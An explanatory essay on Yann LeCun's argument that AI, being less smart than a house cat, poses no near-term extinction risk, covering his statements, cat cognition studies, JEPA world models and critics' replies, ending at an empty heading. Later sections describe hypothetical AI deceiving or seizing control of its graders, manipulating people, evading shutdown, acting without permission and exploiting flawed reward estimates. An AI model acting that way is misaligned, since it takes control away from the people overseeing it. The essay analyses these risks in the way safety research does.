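# Yann LeCun's claim that AI is not yet as smart as a house cat, as an answer to fears of human extinction

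## What did LeCun say about cats, and how does it answer fears of extinction?

Yann LeCun is a French computer scientist who helped invent convolutional neural networks, which made automatic image recognition work well. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. In 2013 he joined Facebook, now Meta, where he founded the AI research laboratory and was chief AI scientist until late 2025. For years he has told audiences that no AI system is as smart as a house cat, and since 2023 he has also used the comparison to answer people who fear that AI could wipe out humanity. As recently as April 2026, he told an audience that systems which manipulate language "fool us into thinking they are smart", according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026).

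LeCun is responding to fears of existential risk, the risk that something kills all humans or permanently ruins humanity's future. People who see AI as such a risk mostly fear machines that are more capable than humans and have aims that humans did not intend and could not correct. The field of alignment tries to prevent this by making AI systems pursue what their makers or users intend. Most of the argument since 2023 has been about large language models (LLMs), the systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals. An LLM is a neural network that a developer first trains to predict the next piece of text, and usually trains further to follow instructions, reason and use tools.

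### The record to the end of 2024

LeCun compared AI to a rat before he compared it to a house cat. At a World Science Festival in New York, he and Josh Tenenbaum, a fellow AI researcher, agreed that a rat is smarter than Google, as AZERTAC's *Rats smarter than Google?* reported. LeCun said of the search engine, "It's rote learning; there's no understanding", and he later made the same complaint about chatbots. He made the house cat comparison in a talk around 2018, according to The Decoder, an AI news site.

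LeCun gave the fullest early version of the cat comparison in *Yann LeCun*, a long 2022 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast. He said the most intelligent machines "don't have as much common sense as a house cat". Cats, he argued, have causal models, since many of them can work out how to act on the world to get what they want. They also have a fine sense of intuitive physics, especially of how their own bodies and their prey move, all with about 800 million neurons. He added that cats "don't do a whole lot of reasoning". He concluded that there was little point in researchers worrying about human-style planning and reasoning until somebody could reproduce what cats do. In another interview, *Meta's AI guru LeCun*, he again proposed starting with the cat's common sense.

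The audience for such remarks changed after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. In June 2023 LeCun gave a talk at VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris. CNBC covered it in *Artificial intelligence is not yet as smart as a dog* (2023). He said that an AI system could now pass the American bar exam but could not load a dishwasher, which a ten-year-old could "learn in 10 minutes". He concluded that the field was missing something big that it would need even to match a dog's intelligence. Business Insider's *Chatbots like ChatGPT aren't as smart as dogs or cats yet* (2023) included cats in the comparison. Neowin's *Generative AI still not as intelligent as a dog* reports that he also said at VivaTech that AI might one day surpass human intelligence and that people should not see this as a threat.

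LeCun explicitly linked the cat comparison to extinction that October, in an interview with the Financial Times. According to Gizmodo's *Meta’s Chief AI Guy Says Don’t Regulate Us*, he called it counterproductive to regulate AI now because of existential risk, since nobody had systems "that can even rival cat in terms of learning capabilities". Hinton had recently come out in favor of regulation, and LeCun dismissed Hinton's fears.

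In February 2024 he made the argument at the World Governments Summit in Dubai, in a session the organisers had titled "Will AI Lead Us to Our End?", according to the World Governments Summit's *Dr. Yann LeCun*. Gulf Today's *AI will not replace humans any time soon* (2024) reports that he said AI's cognitive abilities were below those of cats and dogs. Two days later the Observer, a New York outlet, published the most quoted version of the argument in *Meta's A.I. Chief Yann LeCun Explains Why a House Cat Is Smarter* (2024): "A cat can remember, can understand the physical world, can plan complex actions". He added that a cat can also reason a little, and that it does all this much better than the biggest LLMs. In 2022 he had credited cats with less ability to reason.

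In Dubai, LeCun also multiplied a cat's 800 million neurons by 2,000 to get 1.6 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. He treats these as the counterpart of a network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. According to an unofficial account that the Observer repeated, OpenAI's GPT-4 consisted of eight models with 220 billion parameters each, or 1.76 trillion in all. The multiplier is rough (he had used 1,000 on the podcast), but the conclusion is the same with either figure. By LeCun's own count, the largest models of early 2024 were already about as big as a cat's brain, so size was not what they lacked.

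LeCun's cat remark is best known from a post on X in May 2024. Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* that Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's work on alignment, resigned that month, saying that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". In a thread that the blogger thezvi reprinted in full in *OpenAI*, Leike wrote that people urgently had to work out "how to steer and control AI systems much smarter than us". LeCun's post puts nearly the same words in quotation marks, so he was almost certainly answering Leike. He wrote that before "urgently figuring out how to control AI systems much smarter than us", the field needed "the beginning of a hint of a design" for something smarter than a house cat. He said Leike's sense of urgency revealed "an extremely distorted view of reality". Decision Management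 Community's blog post *Yann LeCun* preserves a longer text, in which LeCun predicted that AI would take years to reach the level of a cat and more years to match a person.

LeCun gave his bluntest answer in October 2024, when the Wall Street Journal asked whether AI would become smart enough to threaten humanity. According to TechSpot, he replied, "You're going to have to pardon my French, but that's complete B.S." The newspaper titled its podcast on the interview *Why One AI Godfather Says AI Is Dumber Than a Cat* (2024). On 18 October, he told more than a thousand people at Columbia University that many animals can plan in ways that LLMs cannot, according to Currin (2024), in *Meta’s Yann LeCun Asks How AIs will Match — and Exceed — Human-level Intelligence*.

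### The argument, step by step

LeCun makes the argument piecemeal, in posts and on stages. Put together, it runs as follows.

1. A cat has a model of the physical world, lasting memory, some ability to reason and the ability to plan.
2. Current AI systems lack these things, or have much less of them than a cat.
3. Nobody has a design for a machine that would have them.
4. Machines will reach the level of a cat before they reach the level of a human, and each stage will take years.
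5. Engineers can make a machine safe only once they have a design to work on.
6. Therefore it is premature to treat the control of smarter-than-human machines as urgent.

The first two premises make the headlines. In support of the second, LeCun told the Financial Times that AI models "just do not understand how the world works" and can neither plan nor really reason. His grounds are technical and concern how the models learn from text. But the May 2024 post relies most on the third premise, which describes the state of research at a particular date. One successful design would make that premise false, whether or not the others held.

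Premise 4 contains two claims, one about order and one about speed. The claim about order assumes that intelligence can be ranked on something like a single scale, with cats below humans. One objection is that a machine might be far better than humans at law or mathematics and still far worse than a cat at getting onto a shelf. LeCun anticipated this objection in the same post, where he granted that LLMs have "superhuman knowledge accumulation and retrieval abilities" and warned readers not to confuse those with actual intelligence. His reply depends largely on whether the things LLMs do well count as retrieval, and the answer to that can change as the models change.

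Premise 5 comes from aviation. Nobody could have made long-haul jets safe, LeCun argues, before anyone had invented the turbojet.

The argument also needs an assumption that is missing from the list, that a machine without a cat's abilities cannot endanger humanity. Without it, premises 1 to 5 would show only that smarter-than-human machines are some way off, and a less capable system might still do terrible damage. LeCun appears to hold this assumption. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI safety*, a summary on a forum for effective altruists, says he agrees with many safety researchers that models which write text one piece at a time are uncontrollable, but thinks they are too weak for that to matter much. In Dubai, for example, he rejected as false the stories that an LLM could give someone instructions for a chemical or biological weapon. Such systems learn from public data, he said, and "can't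 really invent anything, at least today".

The words "at least today" matter because people often credit LeCun with a stronger claim than he makes. He has no doubt that AI will eventually overtake human abilities, according to The Independent's *‘Godfather of AI’ explains why today’s artificial intelligence ‘sucks’*, but he denies that this will happen soon and expects it to need a totally different kind of technology. He also told his critics that making AI safe would not be easy, and in the full title of the Columbia lecture he promised systems that are "steerable and safe". The cat comparison is an argument about timing. His other argument against the fear of extinction, that intelligence brings no wish to dominate, does not depend on it.

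### How smart is a cat?

Psychologists have tested parts of Premise 1, which is about animals, and the results are more mixed than LeCun's praise of cats suggests.

Object permanence is the understanding that a thing goes on existing when it is out of sight. *Object permanence and working memory in cats* (Goulet, Doré and Rousseau, 1994) reports four experiments on it. In the easy version, the cat watches an object disappear behind one screen or several in succession, then looks for it. Cats do this well. In the hard version, the object goes into a container, the container moves to a screen, and the experimenter transfers the object behind the screen, out of the cat's sight. A cat that inferred the hidden step would search behind the screen, but the cats searched at or near the container, where they had last seen the object. The researchers concluded that cats keep track of movements they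 have perceived and cannot infer those they have not. Human children usually manage the hard version before they are two.

String-pulling tests are used to study whether animals understand cause and effect. For a 2009 paper, *Domestic cats (Felis catus) do not show causal understanding in a string-pulling task*, Whitt, Douglas, Osthaus and colleagues tested fifteen cats with a treat that was out of reach but attached to a string. With one string, every cat pulled it and got the food. With two parallel strings, only one of which had food on the end, no cat consistently chose the right one. When the two strings crossed, one cat reliably pulled the wrong string and the others did no better than chance. The cats had apparently learned that pulling strings tends to produce food, but not that the string has to be connected to the food.

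Cats did better in a test that relied on hearing. In *There's no ball without noise*, from 2016, Takagi and colleagues shook a container in front of thirty cats, sometimes with a rattle and sometimes in silence, and then turned it over. On half the trials the outcome was physically impossible, with either a rattle but no object, or silence and then an object falling out. The cats looked longer at those outcomes, which suggests they had expected something else. Developmental psychologists use the same measure with babies, and LeCun likes to cite babies' reactions to a floating object as a sign of intuitive physics. The researchers suggested that hunting by ear may favour this kind of inference in cats.

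Null results are weaker evidence than positive ones, especially with cats, which may fail a test because they are bored. Still, these studies suggest that cats have a good model of some parts of the world, mostly those that matter for catching things, and a poor model of others. That fits what LeCun said on the podcast about bodies and prey better than his claim in Dubai that cats "plan complex actions". None of the three studies measures what is probably the cat's best skill, moving its body quickly through a cluttered space, so they do not show that he picked a bad example. They do show that "as smart as a cat" is not a single level that a machine could reach all at once, since a program might solve the crossed-strings test that fifteen cats failed and still be useless in a kitchen.

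LeCun offers no test that would settle whether AI is as smart as a house cat. On the podcast, Fridman asked him how much knowledge a machine would need to be a house cat. "I don't even know how to measure an answer to that question," LeCun replied, adding only that whatever it was, it fitted into about 800 million neurons. His public examples don't provide a test either. The best-known is loading a dishwasher, which a ten-year-old can do but a cat can't, so a machine that fails at it could still be as smart as a cat.

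LeCun's wording also changes. In 2022 he said machines lacked a cat's common sense, in the Financial Times he said they could not rival its capacity to learn, and by May 2024 he was saying that we lacked a design for a system smarter than a cat. These claims call for different measurements. A robot that could jump onto any shelf in the house after ten million falls in simulation would match a cat at jumping but still be far worse at learning.

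## Why does LeCun think language models lack a cat's understanding, and what would he build instead?

LeCun's technical complaint is mostly about learning. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours of practice, while self-driving systems are still less reliable than human drivers after millions of simulated trials. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun (2022) suggested that the difference lies in world models, the internal models that humans and many animals use to predict how a situation will change, including as a result of their own actions. An animal with a good world model can rule out most bad actions without trying them. He wrote that LLMs have picked up a surprising amount of background knowledge from text, but that this knowledge is shallow because much of common sense is never written down.

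LeCun has offered three calculations to show that making LLMs bigger and training them on more text would not give them a cat's understanding.

### The case against bigger language models

The first argument is the calculation from Dubai, which put a cat's brain, with 800 million neurons, at about the size of the largest LLMs. Neuron counts for cats vary a good deal, partly because some cover the whole brain and others only the cerebral cortex, its outer layer, which has about 250 million. At LeCun's 2,000 connections per neuron, the lower count gives 500 billion connections. That makes the cat's brain smaller than the biggest LLMs, which helps his case.

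The weak step is treating a connection as equivalent to a parameter. A parameter is a single number that normally stays fixed once training ends, while a synapse, the connection between two neurons, keeps changing in strength, and nobody knows how many parameters it would take to do the work of one synapse. If the answer is a hundred, the cat's brain is still about a hundred times bigger, and size may be the obstacle after all. LeCun has also said that matching the computing power of a human brain would take something like 100,000 to a million graphics chips. A cat has about a hundredth as many neurons as a human, so on the same basis matching its brain would take 1,000 to 10,000 chips, which the large AI companies have long had. But nobody has a reliable way to convert a brain's computing power into a number of chips.

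LeCun compares the data a four-year-old child has seen with the text used to train an LLM. He estimates the child's data by multiplying about 16,000 waking hours by the rate at which data reaches the brain from the eyes. He has changed the inputs over time. In early 2024 he used a rate of 20 megabytes per second, a figure also given in an article by the New York Academy of Sciences, and concluded that the child had seen about 50 times as much data as the LLM. In the later version, according to IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*, the two amounts are comparable, although a person would need half a million years to read the text.

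| | Early 2024 | Later version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LLM's training text | 10 trillion tokens × 2 bytes = 20 terabytes | 30 trillion tokens × 3 bytes = 90 terabytes |
| Child's visual input | 16,000 hours at 20 MB per second = about 1,150 terabytes | 16,000 hours at 2 MB per second = about 115 terabytes |
| Child's data divided by LLM's | about 58 | about 1.3 |

A token is a word or part of a word. Growth in training text accounts for a factor of 4.5 in this change. The rest comes from LeCun's tenfold cut to his estimate of what the eyes send. François Chollet, another AI researcher, has put the real information content of vision at under one megabyte per second. With that figure, the LLM's training text contains more information than the eyes send.

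So the argument no longer shows that LLMs are short of data. The remaining claim is about the kind of data. A child's data comes from watching things move, fall and block one another, and books contain very little of that. Each frame of video is nearly the same as the one before, so a byte of video carries less new information than a byte of text. LeCun would not see this repetition as a drawback, because in his account a system learns by capturing how the parts of its input depend on one another. The argument is also weaker against models that train on images and video as well as text, as many of those still called LLMs now do.

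The third argument is the boldest. In *Objective-Driven AI* (2023), the slides for a talk at MIT, LeCun declared that LLMs "are doomed" because they write one token after another. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. Then an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 0.001, that is about 37% for 1,000 tokens and 0.005% for 10,000. LeCun added that the problem was "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

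The algebra is right, but it assumes that every token carries the same independent risk of error and that no mistake can be undone. If all the errors instead fall in one answer out of a hundred, and a tenth of that answer's tokens are wrong, the average error rate is still 0.001 per token, but 99% of the answers are right, however long they are.

Correction matters even more. Let r be the chance, at each token, that a model which has gone wrong gets back on track. In the long run, the model is on track r/(e + r) of the time. With e = 0.001 and r = 0.01, that is about 91%, whether the output runs to 10,000 tokens or a million. Models do recover in practice. They can reconsider a step before answering, and a coding agent can run its code and read the error message. These models still write one token after another, even if one calls this a redesign, and they now complete software tasks far longer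 than the formula would allow. The same slides listed mathematics and tool use among the things LLMs are not good for, but both have since become strengths.

### Predicting embeddings instead of pixels

LeCun thinks it would be a mistake to make up for the limits of text by training the same sort of network to predict the next frame of a video. A network can give each possible next token a probability because the list of tokens is finite, but nobody can list every possible next frame. In LeCun's example, a car comes to a fork in the road. A network that must predict a single picture, and is penalized for every wrong pixel, does best by producing a blur of the car going left and the car going right. It also uses much of its capacity on details that nobody could predict and few would need to, such as ripples on a pond or the leaves of a tree in the wind.

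His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). It predicts an embedding of the next frame, a list of numbers that represents the frame and can leave out the leaves. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, give the simplest version, with LeCun among the co-authors. An encoder turns the frame at time t, oₜ, into an embedding zₜ. A predictor takes that embedding and an action aₜ and produces a guess, ẑₜ₊₁, at the next embedding:

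zₜ = enc(oₜ)

ẑₜ₊₁ = pred(zₜ, aₜ)

Training then adjusts both networks to reduce the squared distance between the guess and the embedding of the frame that actually came next:

prediction loss = ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖²

LeCun's 2022 design handles cases like the fork by giving the predictor an extra input that stands for whatever the past does not determine. One value means left and another means right, so the predictor can make a sharp prediction for each instead of a single blurred one.

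Training can change the embeddings the encoder produces, and the easiest way to make them predictable is to make them all the same. If every frame gets the embedding (0, 0, 0, …), the predictor is always right and the loss is zero, but the network has learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse, and much of the work on JEPAs since 2022 has gone into preventing it. One common method computes the target embeddings with a second encoder, whose weights are a slowly updated average of the first encoder's, so training cannot directly make the targets easier to predict. LeCun favoured adding terms to the loss that keep each number in the embedding varying between inputs and stop the numbers from duplicating each other.

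Maes and colleagues need only one extra term. They project the embeddings onto 1,024 random directions and penalise the network according to how far the values along each direction depart from a bell curve. Collapsed embeddings would form a single spike in every direction, which is very far from a bell curve. A theorem from 1936 shows that points with the right shape in every direction have the right shape overall, although 1,024 directions are only a sample.

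### Planning a jump

A world model is useful because an agent can try out actions in it. LeCun's 2022 design adds a cost module, which scores how bad a state is for the system, and an actor, which proposes actions. In this design, for example, a cat that wants to get onto a shelf would go through these steps.

1. Perception produces an embedding of the present state: cat on the floor, shelf 120 centimetres up.
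2. The actor proposes some sequences of actions, say a weak, a medium and a hard push with the back legs.
3. The world model predicts where each would lead. After the weak push the cat falls back to the floor, after the medium one it lands on the shelf, and after the hard one it lands and skids into the wall.
4. The cost module scores the predictions. With invented numbers, these might be 12 for still being on the floor, 0 for the shelf and 5 for the bump.
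5. The actor tries variations on the cheapest plan until the cost stops falling.
6. The cat carries out the first action, looks again and repeats the process.

The actor searches for the actions a₀, a₁, … that minimise C(s₁) + C(s₂) + … + C(s_T), where C is the cost and the world model predicts each state s from the previous state and action. Engineers have controlled machines this way for decades and call it model-predictive control. LeCun's version is new in that the system learns the world model, and part of the cost, from experience. Because the search is slow, he would also train a second network to copy its results, so that a practised jump needs no planning.

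Crossing a room takes many more steps than a jump, and LeCun's example, going from his office at New York University to Paris, takes millions of small movements. He proposes a stack of world models. The upper ones predict coarsely and far ahead, and set goals such as "get to the airport" for the ones below. This is the least finished part of the design. LeCun called the module meant to break a task into subgoals "the most mysterious" and left open how it could learn to do so.

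LeCun calls a system built on these lines objective-driven AI, and his promise of machines that are "steerable and safe" depends on it. Developers train an LLM to behave well using examples and people's ratings, but an unusual prompt may defeat the tendencies it learns. An objective-driven system searches for a plan that minimises both the cost for the task and guardrail costs that training cannot alter. A plan that leads to a forbidden state scores badly, so the actor drops it before acting. LeCun wrote that minimising the costs "gives guarantees". Even a chatbot could work this way, by searching for an answer with a low cost in embedding space and leaving an LLM to put it into words.

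The guarantees cover only what the system can foresee and score, so it will go ahead with a harmful plan if its world model fails to predict the harm or its cost module fails to recognise it. The same slides list planning with inaccurate world models among the unsolved problems. The fixed part of the cost, which LeCun calls the intrinsic cost, sets the system's goals, and alignment researchers doubt that anyone knows how to write a safe one.

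### What JEPA systems can do so far

The best-known test of the idea came from Meta while LeCun was still there. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video by hiding patches of each clip and having the network predict their embeddings. They then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on under 62 hours of robot arm video. This video came with a record of the arm's movements but no labels for the task or whether the attempt succeeded. To test the system, they set up the same type of arm in two labs that were not in the training data, gave the system a photograph of the goal and had it plan the arm's movements. They compared it with Octo, a robot model that learns by imitating demonstrations.

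| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Move the gripper to a point | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup / a box | 65% / 25% | 15% / 0% |
| Move while holding a cup / a box | 75% / 75% | 15% / 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup / a box | 80% / 65% | 15% / 10% |

These are rough averages, from ten trials per task in each lab. The system apparently did better at picking up and placing a box than at only grasping it, perhaps because the researchers also gave it two photographs of intermediate stages in the longer task. They had to try several camera positions to find one that worked. Still, the comparison with Cosmos, a model that generates video, supports LeCun on one important point. Planning each action took four minutes with Cosmos, against 16 seconds with V-JEPA 2, and Cosmos never succeeded in picking up and placing either object.

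Sixteen seconds is a long time for a movement of at most 13 centimetres, and a cat is much faster. The amount of video also weakens the argument about data. A shortage of video cannot be the whole problem, because a million hours is more than 60 times as long as the four-year-old in LeCun's example has been awake, and the resulting arm still dropped or missed things a toddler can pick up.

JEPAs also suffer from compounding errors. To look several steps ahead, the predictor has to build on its own earlier predictions, and Assran and colleagues report that it becomes less accurate the further ahead it looks. Their system copes by carrying out one action, looking through the camera and planning again. The new information keeps errors from piling up, just as running its code can help an LLM agent recover from a bug. LeCun's formula is therefore a weak reason to prefer JEPAs to LLMs.

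Planning has become much faster since then, at least on small problems. LeWorldModel has 15 million parameters and trains on a single graphics chip in a few hours. On simulated tasks such as pushing a block into position, it plans in under a second, up to 48 times faster than a rival world model built on a large pretrained encoder. Maes and colleagues also gave it a version of the test Takagi's team gave to cats, measuring its prediction error when something odd happened. The error jumped when an object teleported and rose much less when an object changed colour, which suggests that the embeddings had captured something about how objects move. But LeWorldModel did worse than its rivals on the simplest task, moving between two rooms, and it can plan only a short way ahead.

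After leaving Meta, LeCun founded the company Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs to develop world models. He chairs it, and the French entrepreneur Alexandre LeBrun runs it.

Meta has continued to work on JEPAs without him. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, October 2026) describes a family of predictors with 22 million to 8 billion parameters, the most yet for a JEPA, trained on about 15,000 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot. Prediction error fell smoothly enough with computing power that the researchers could forecast how the largest models would do. On a real robot arm, given a single photograph of the final state and none of the steps in between, the largest model succeeded in 67% of attempts at grasping, 50% at lifting and 27% at picking something up and placing it. π0.5, a model that takes written instructions, succeeded in 53% of attempts at that last task,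 but only 5% at grasping and none at lifting. The researchers warn against a direct comparison because the two kinds of model get different instructions and different training.

The same paper identifies a weakness in the usual way of training these systems. When the arm had to reach around an obstacle in simulation, bigger models were not reliably better, and one with 300 million parameters beat one with a billion. The researchers traced this to training in which the predictor worked from its own output for only two steps. After they lengthened that to ten and used sharper images, performance again rose steadily with computing power. Even so, no model could push an object towards a target until its training had used about 10²² arithmetic operations, and only those with at least 2 billion parameters reliably kept hold of what they had grasped. Size therefore matters a good deal to the design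 LeCun wants in place of LLMs, even if it may not be what LLMs lack. Zholus and colleagues think their models have now learned nearly all they can from the data, and that further progress will probably require more, and more varied, recordings of robots at work.

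## Does it follow that worrying about extinction is premature?

LeCun defended his conclusion at the Munk Debate in Toronto in June 2023. The motion was that AI research and development "poses an existential threat" (Munk Debates, *Munk Dialogue on AI*, 2023). Bengio and Max Tegmark of MIT argued for it, and LeCun and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute argued against it. Two-thirds of the audience backed the motion beforehand, and Munk Debates (2023) reported that only 3% changed their minds.

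A few days later Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, published a critique of the debate. His critique is useful because he agreed with LeCun that LLMs were a dead end. According to Byrnes, Mitchell saw no existential risk in the foreseeable future. LeCun thought human-level AI might arrive in five to twenty years, though not through LLMs, and that engineers would make it safe.

### A danger that is years away

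Byrnes complained that the debaters kept arguing about dates, though the motion didn't mention one. If astronomers found a giant meteor due to hit the Earth in 2123, he wrote, nobody would question calling it an existential threat. People already look thirty years ahead when they plan cities or save for retirement.

LeCun wrote in 2023 that worrying about the alignment of superhuman AI at that point was like worrying about turbojet safety in 1920. Engineers, he argued, build a prototype, try it on a small scale and fix what goes wrong before deploying it widely. In his view, getting AI slightly wrong might hurt some people, as cars and aircraft have, but it would not wipe out humanity. Until somebody has a "semi credible design", he added, "we are discussing the sex of angels", an idiom for pointless debate.

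The meteor and the turbojet differ in what people can usefully do beforehand. Astronomers who know a meteor's path can start work on deflecting it. An engineer who worried about jet engines in 1920, seventeen years before one first ran, might well have worked on the wrong problems. That is a good argument against detailed safety work on machines nobody can describe.

But whether work on AI safety is premature also depends on how long it will take, since it has to be finished before the danger arrives. LeCun has said a lot about how far away the danger is and much less about how long making AI safe will take, but the jetliners he compares AI to took decades to make reliable. If making AI safe takes about as long, and the danger was five to twenty years away in 2023, the work is already late.

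LeCun avoids this conclusion because he expects the early failures to be small enough to learn from, as they were in aviation. In Seoul in October 2026, he said that AI advances gradually and in many separate fields, so an all-powerful system could not suddenly appear. He also said that with proper safety standards, developing AI would be safer than building jets (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). His critics doubt that people could still fix things after the first serious failure, and comparisons with aviation or astronomy can't settle that question.

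Byrnes thought part of the disagreement was about point of view. An outsider can observe that fires rarely spread through a modern city and conclude that they are no great threat, but the fire chief cannot reason that way, because the fire department and building codes are what keep fires from spreading. LeCun, who expects engineers to solve the problem, talks like the outsider, while Bengio and Tegmark wanted people to admit the danger so that somebody would solve it.

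LeCun also objects that worry does harm. Fortune (2026) quoted him in May as saying that a small proportion of high school students were depressed because they had read that AI would cause human extinction. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he called the concentration of power in proprietary AI "a much bigger danger than everything else", and complained about people who want to keep AI locked up for security. These are reasons to be careful about what people say and what laws they pass, but they don't make extinction less likely. Byrnes treated risk and policy as separate questions. He put the chance of extinction above 10% within fifty years, yet was mildly opposed to a proposed ban on large training runs.

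### Dangerous at some things and clumsy at others

A machine might become dangerous at hacking, persuasion or research before it was as smart as a cat, and while it still could not clear a table. In 2023 LeCun himself passed on a list of points from the AI researcher Julian Togelius, one of which was that a "very dumb but specialized entity can kill a smarter one", as a virus can kill a human. The list suggests that intelligence does not automatically bring power. But a virus is much less intelligent than a cat, so being below the cat's level does not by itself make a machine harmless.

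Taking over the world is harder than killing people, and LeCun thinks today's systems lack the abilities it would require. Nam (2026) reports in *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* that LeCun told the Seoul meeting that LLMs do not reliably understand physical laws or predict the consequences of actions. A system with that limitation could hardly plan a takeover. 박 adds that LeCun called AI takeover science fiction and said that current AI, outside mathematics and software development, only replays accumulated human knowledge.

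Those are large exceptions, because hackers attack software and AI researchers write it. A system that was good only at mathematics and software could still be useful for breaking into computers and building its own successor. A world model could also represent a computer network or a negotiation, not just physical things like shelves and dishwashers.

Bengio has put the burden of proof on those who dismiss the risk. When he signed an open letter in 2023 calling for a pause in AI development, he wrote that nobody, including the people who built the largest models, could be certain that such tools would never be used in ways catastrophic to society. By September 2026 he was more specific. In The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026), he names autonomous agents as the central threat because they could breach security and manipulate people, neither of which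 requires a body.

In Toronto in November 2026, Paul Christiano warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers, and he joined the board of OpenAI's foundation that year. By takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in control, and that people who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen against the US military. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continued at full speed.

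Christiano's stated reason is that developers reward a model for getting a high score, which is different from rewarding it for helping people. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports him as warning that models are learning to game the grading. A model trained to get a high score may learn to do so by deceiving the graders or taking control of the grading. This explains why a capable system might act against its supervisors, but it does not show that a system will soon be capable enough to do so. For that, he relies on his forecast of progress. He told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that there was about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence, meaning AI much better than humans at almost everything, within a year if nobody slowed down. He also argued that humans might have little chance of controlling a system even if it had been trained entirely inside a data centre. These are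 one expert's judgements and are not based on a calculation.

LeCun could argue more narrowly that a machine that wiped out humanity would eventually need to do a great deal of physical work, because it would lose the people who run its power stations and make its chips. But it could first get people to do that work. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports Christiano's concern that an AI could recruit human allies and play people with conflicting aims against each other. A lack of physical skill might therefore delay extinction without preventing people from losing control.

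### What would LeCun's own machine want?

LeCun argues that nobody can study a machine's safety without a design for it, but he published a design in 2022. If that design is too sketchy for anyone to judge its safety, it can't support his promise of machines that are "steerable and safe" either. In *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2023) took the design seriously enough to examine what goals such a machine would have.

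The answer depends on the intrinsic cost, the fixed part of the design that sets the system's goals. In his paper, LeCun suggests building in something like pain, hunger and curiosity, along with pleasure in people's company, praise and joy.

For a robot, hunger means a low battery. If the robot works out that its owners might not recharge it, it has a reason to sweet-talk them or, better, to make sure it can recharge without permission. Pain gives it a reason to avoid depending on people who might hurt it, and curiosity gives it a reason to escape people who might give it nothing new to do. Even a robot sent to fetch coffee has a reason to survive, because "you can't fetch the coffee when you're dead", as the computer scientist Stuart Russell says in a line Byrnes quotes. Alignment researchers call this instrumental convergence, meaning that most goals give an agent reason to survive, gain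 resources and resist being changed.

Removing those three drives would not solve the problem. The system probably needs curiosity to learn, and a useful goal such as designing a better solar cell also gives it reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Humans feel hunger and pain and often behave well, but Byrnes points out that most also care about other people's welfare for its own sake. So he turned to the part of the cost that is supposed to make the machine kind.

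The paper devotes only a few phrases to this, so Byrnes had to guess how it would work. In his version, people watch video from the robot's cameras and rate each frame out of ten on five questions: whether the robot is interacting with humans, whether they are joyful, whether it is in their company, whether they are praising it and whether anyone is in pain. Engineers train a network to predict the ratings, add up the first four, subtract the fifth and freeze the result inside the cost module. If the robot straps people into beds and keeps them on a heroin drip, so that they deliriously thank it, it gets ten on each of the first four questions and zero for pain. With equal weights, its total is 40, the maximum, which is more than it would get for a pleasant dinner with one bored guest.

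Engineers could add that case to the training data, but Byrnes thinks the planner would find others. The score is only an estimate, so the cost the planner sees for a plan p is

estimated cost(p) = true cost(p) + error(p)

The planner picks the plan with the lowest estimate, which favours plans whose estimates are far too low. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that one plan in a million has an error big enough to beat every accurately estimated plan. A planner that considers 100 plans has a 0.01% chance of finding one, while a planner that considers ten million will find one more than 99.99% of the time. The problem therefore grows with the planner's ability. Tests on an early, weak version could go well and reveal little about a later one, which is a difficulty for LeCun's plan to make AI safe by gradual refinement.

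The happiness score may be wrong for scenes unlike the ones people rated, and the critic, a trained module that estimates the future cost of a plan, may be wrong for plans unlike anything the system has tried. Penalising unfamiliar plans would help, but Byrnes expects the obvious ways of doing so to severely impair the machine's ability to learn and invent. One reader objected that the cost module would receive embeddings, which are more meaningful than raw video. Byrnes replied that this might reduce errors in the happiness score, but that people would struggle to label embeddings correctly. He also asked how a module that never changes could still interpret embeddings that change as the world model learns.

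In *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, Roman Leventov (2023) proposes a repair that adds an "Altruism Controller" to the version of LeCun's design that stacks several world models. The controller keeps statistics on how much concern for people, rather than for power or resources, usually drives each kind of plan. A robot may give most weight to saving energy when it plans how to move its arm, but it should give most weight to human happiness when it plans its day. If self-interest plays an unusually large part in a plan, the controller makes the system reconsider at a higher level.

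Leventov admitted that the controller might fail and that the robot might tamper with it, in which case "all bets are off". The first person to reply to his post had no idea, even vaguely, what code would carry out the proposal. The proposal also seems to miss Byrnes's main case. The heroin plan scores very high on human happiness, so a controller that checks for too little altruism would let it through.

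Byrnes accepts that the design might be made safe. He cites human brains as evidence that a planner with built-in drives can be kind, although that may depend on growing up in a human body among humans. LeCun's general answer is that engineers never simply "solve" safety, for turbojets or anything else, and will improve the objectives as they go. Both men think the work remains to be done, but Byrnes would do it first, halting the rest of the programme until somebody knew what to put in the cost module.

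### The wish to dominate

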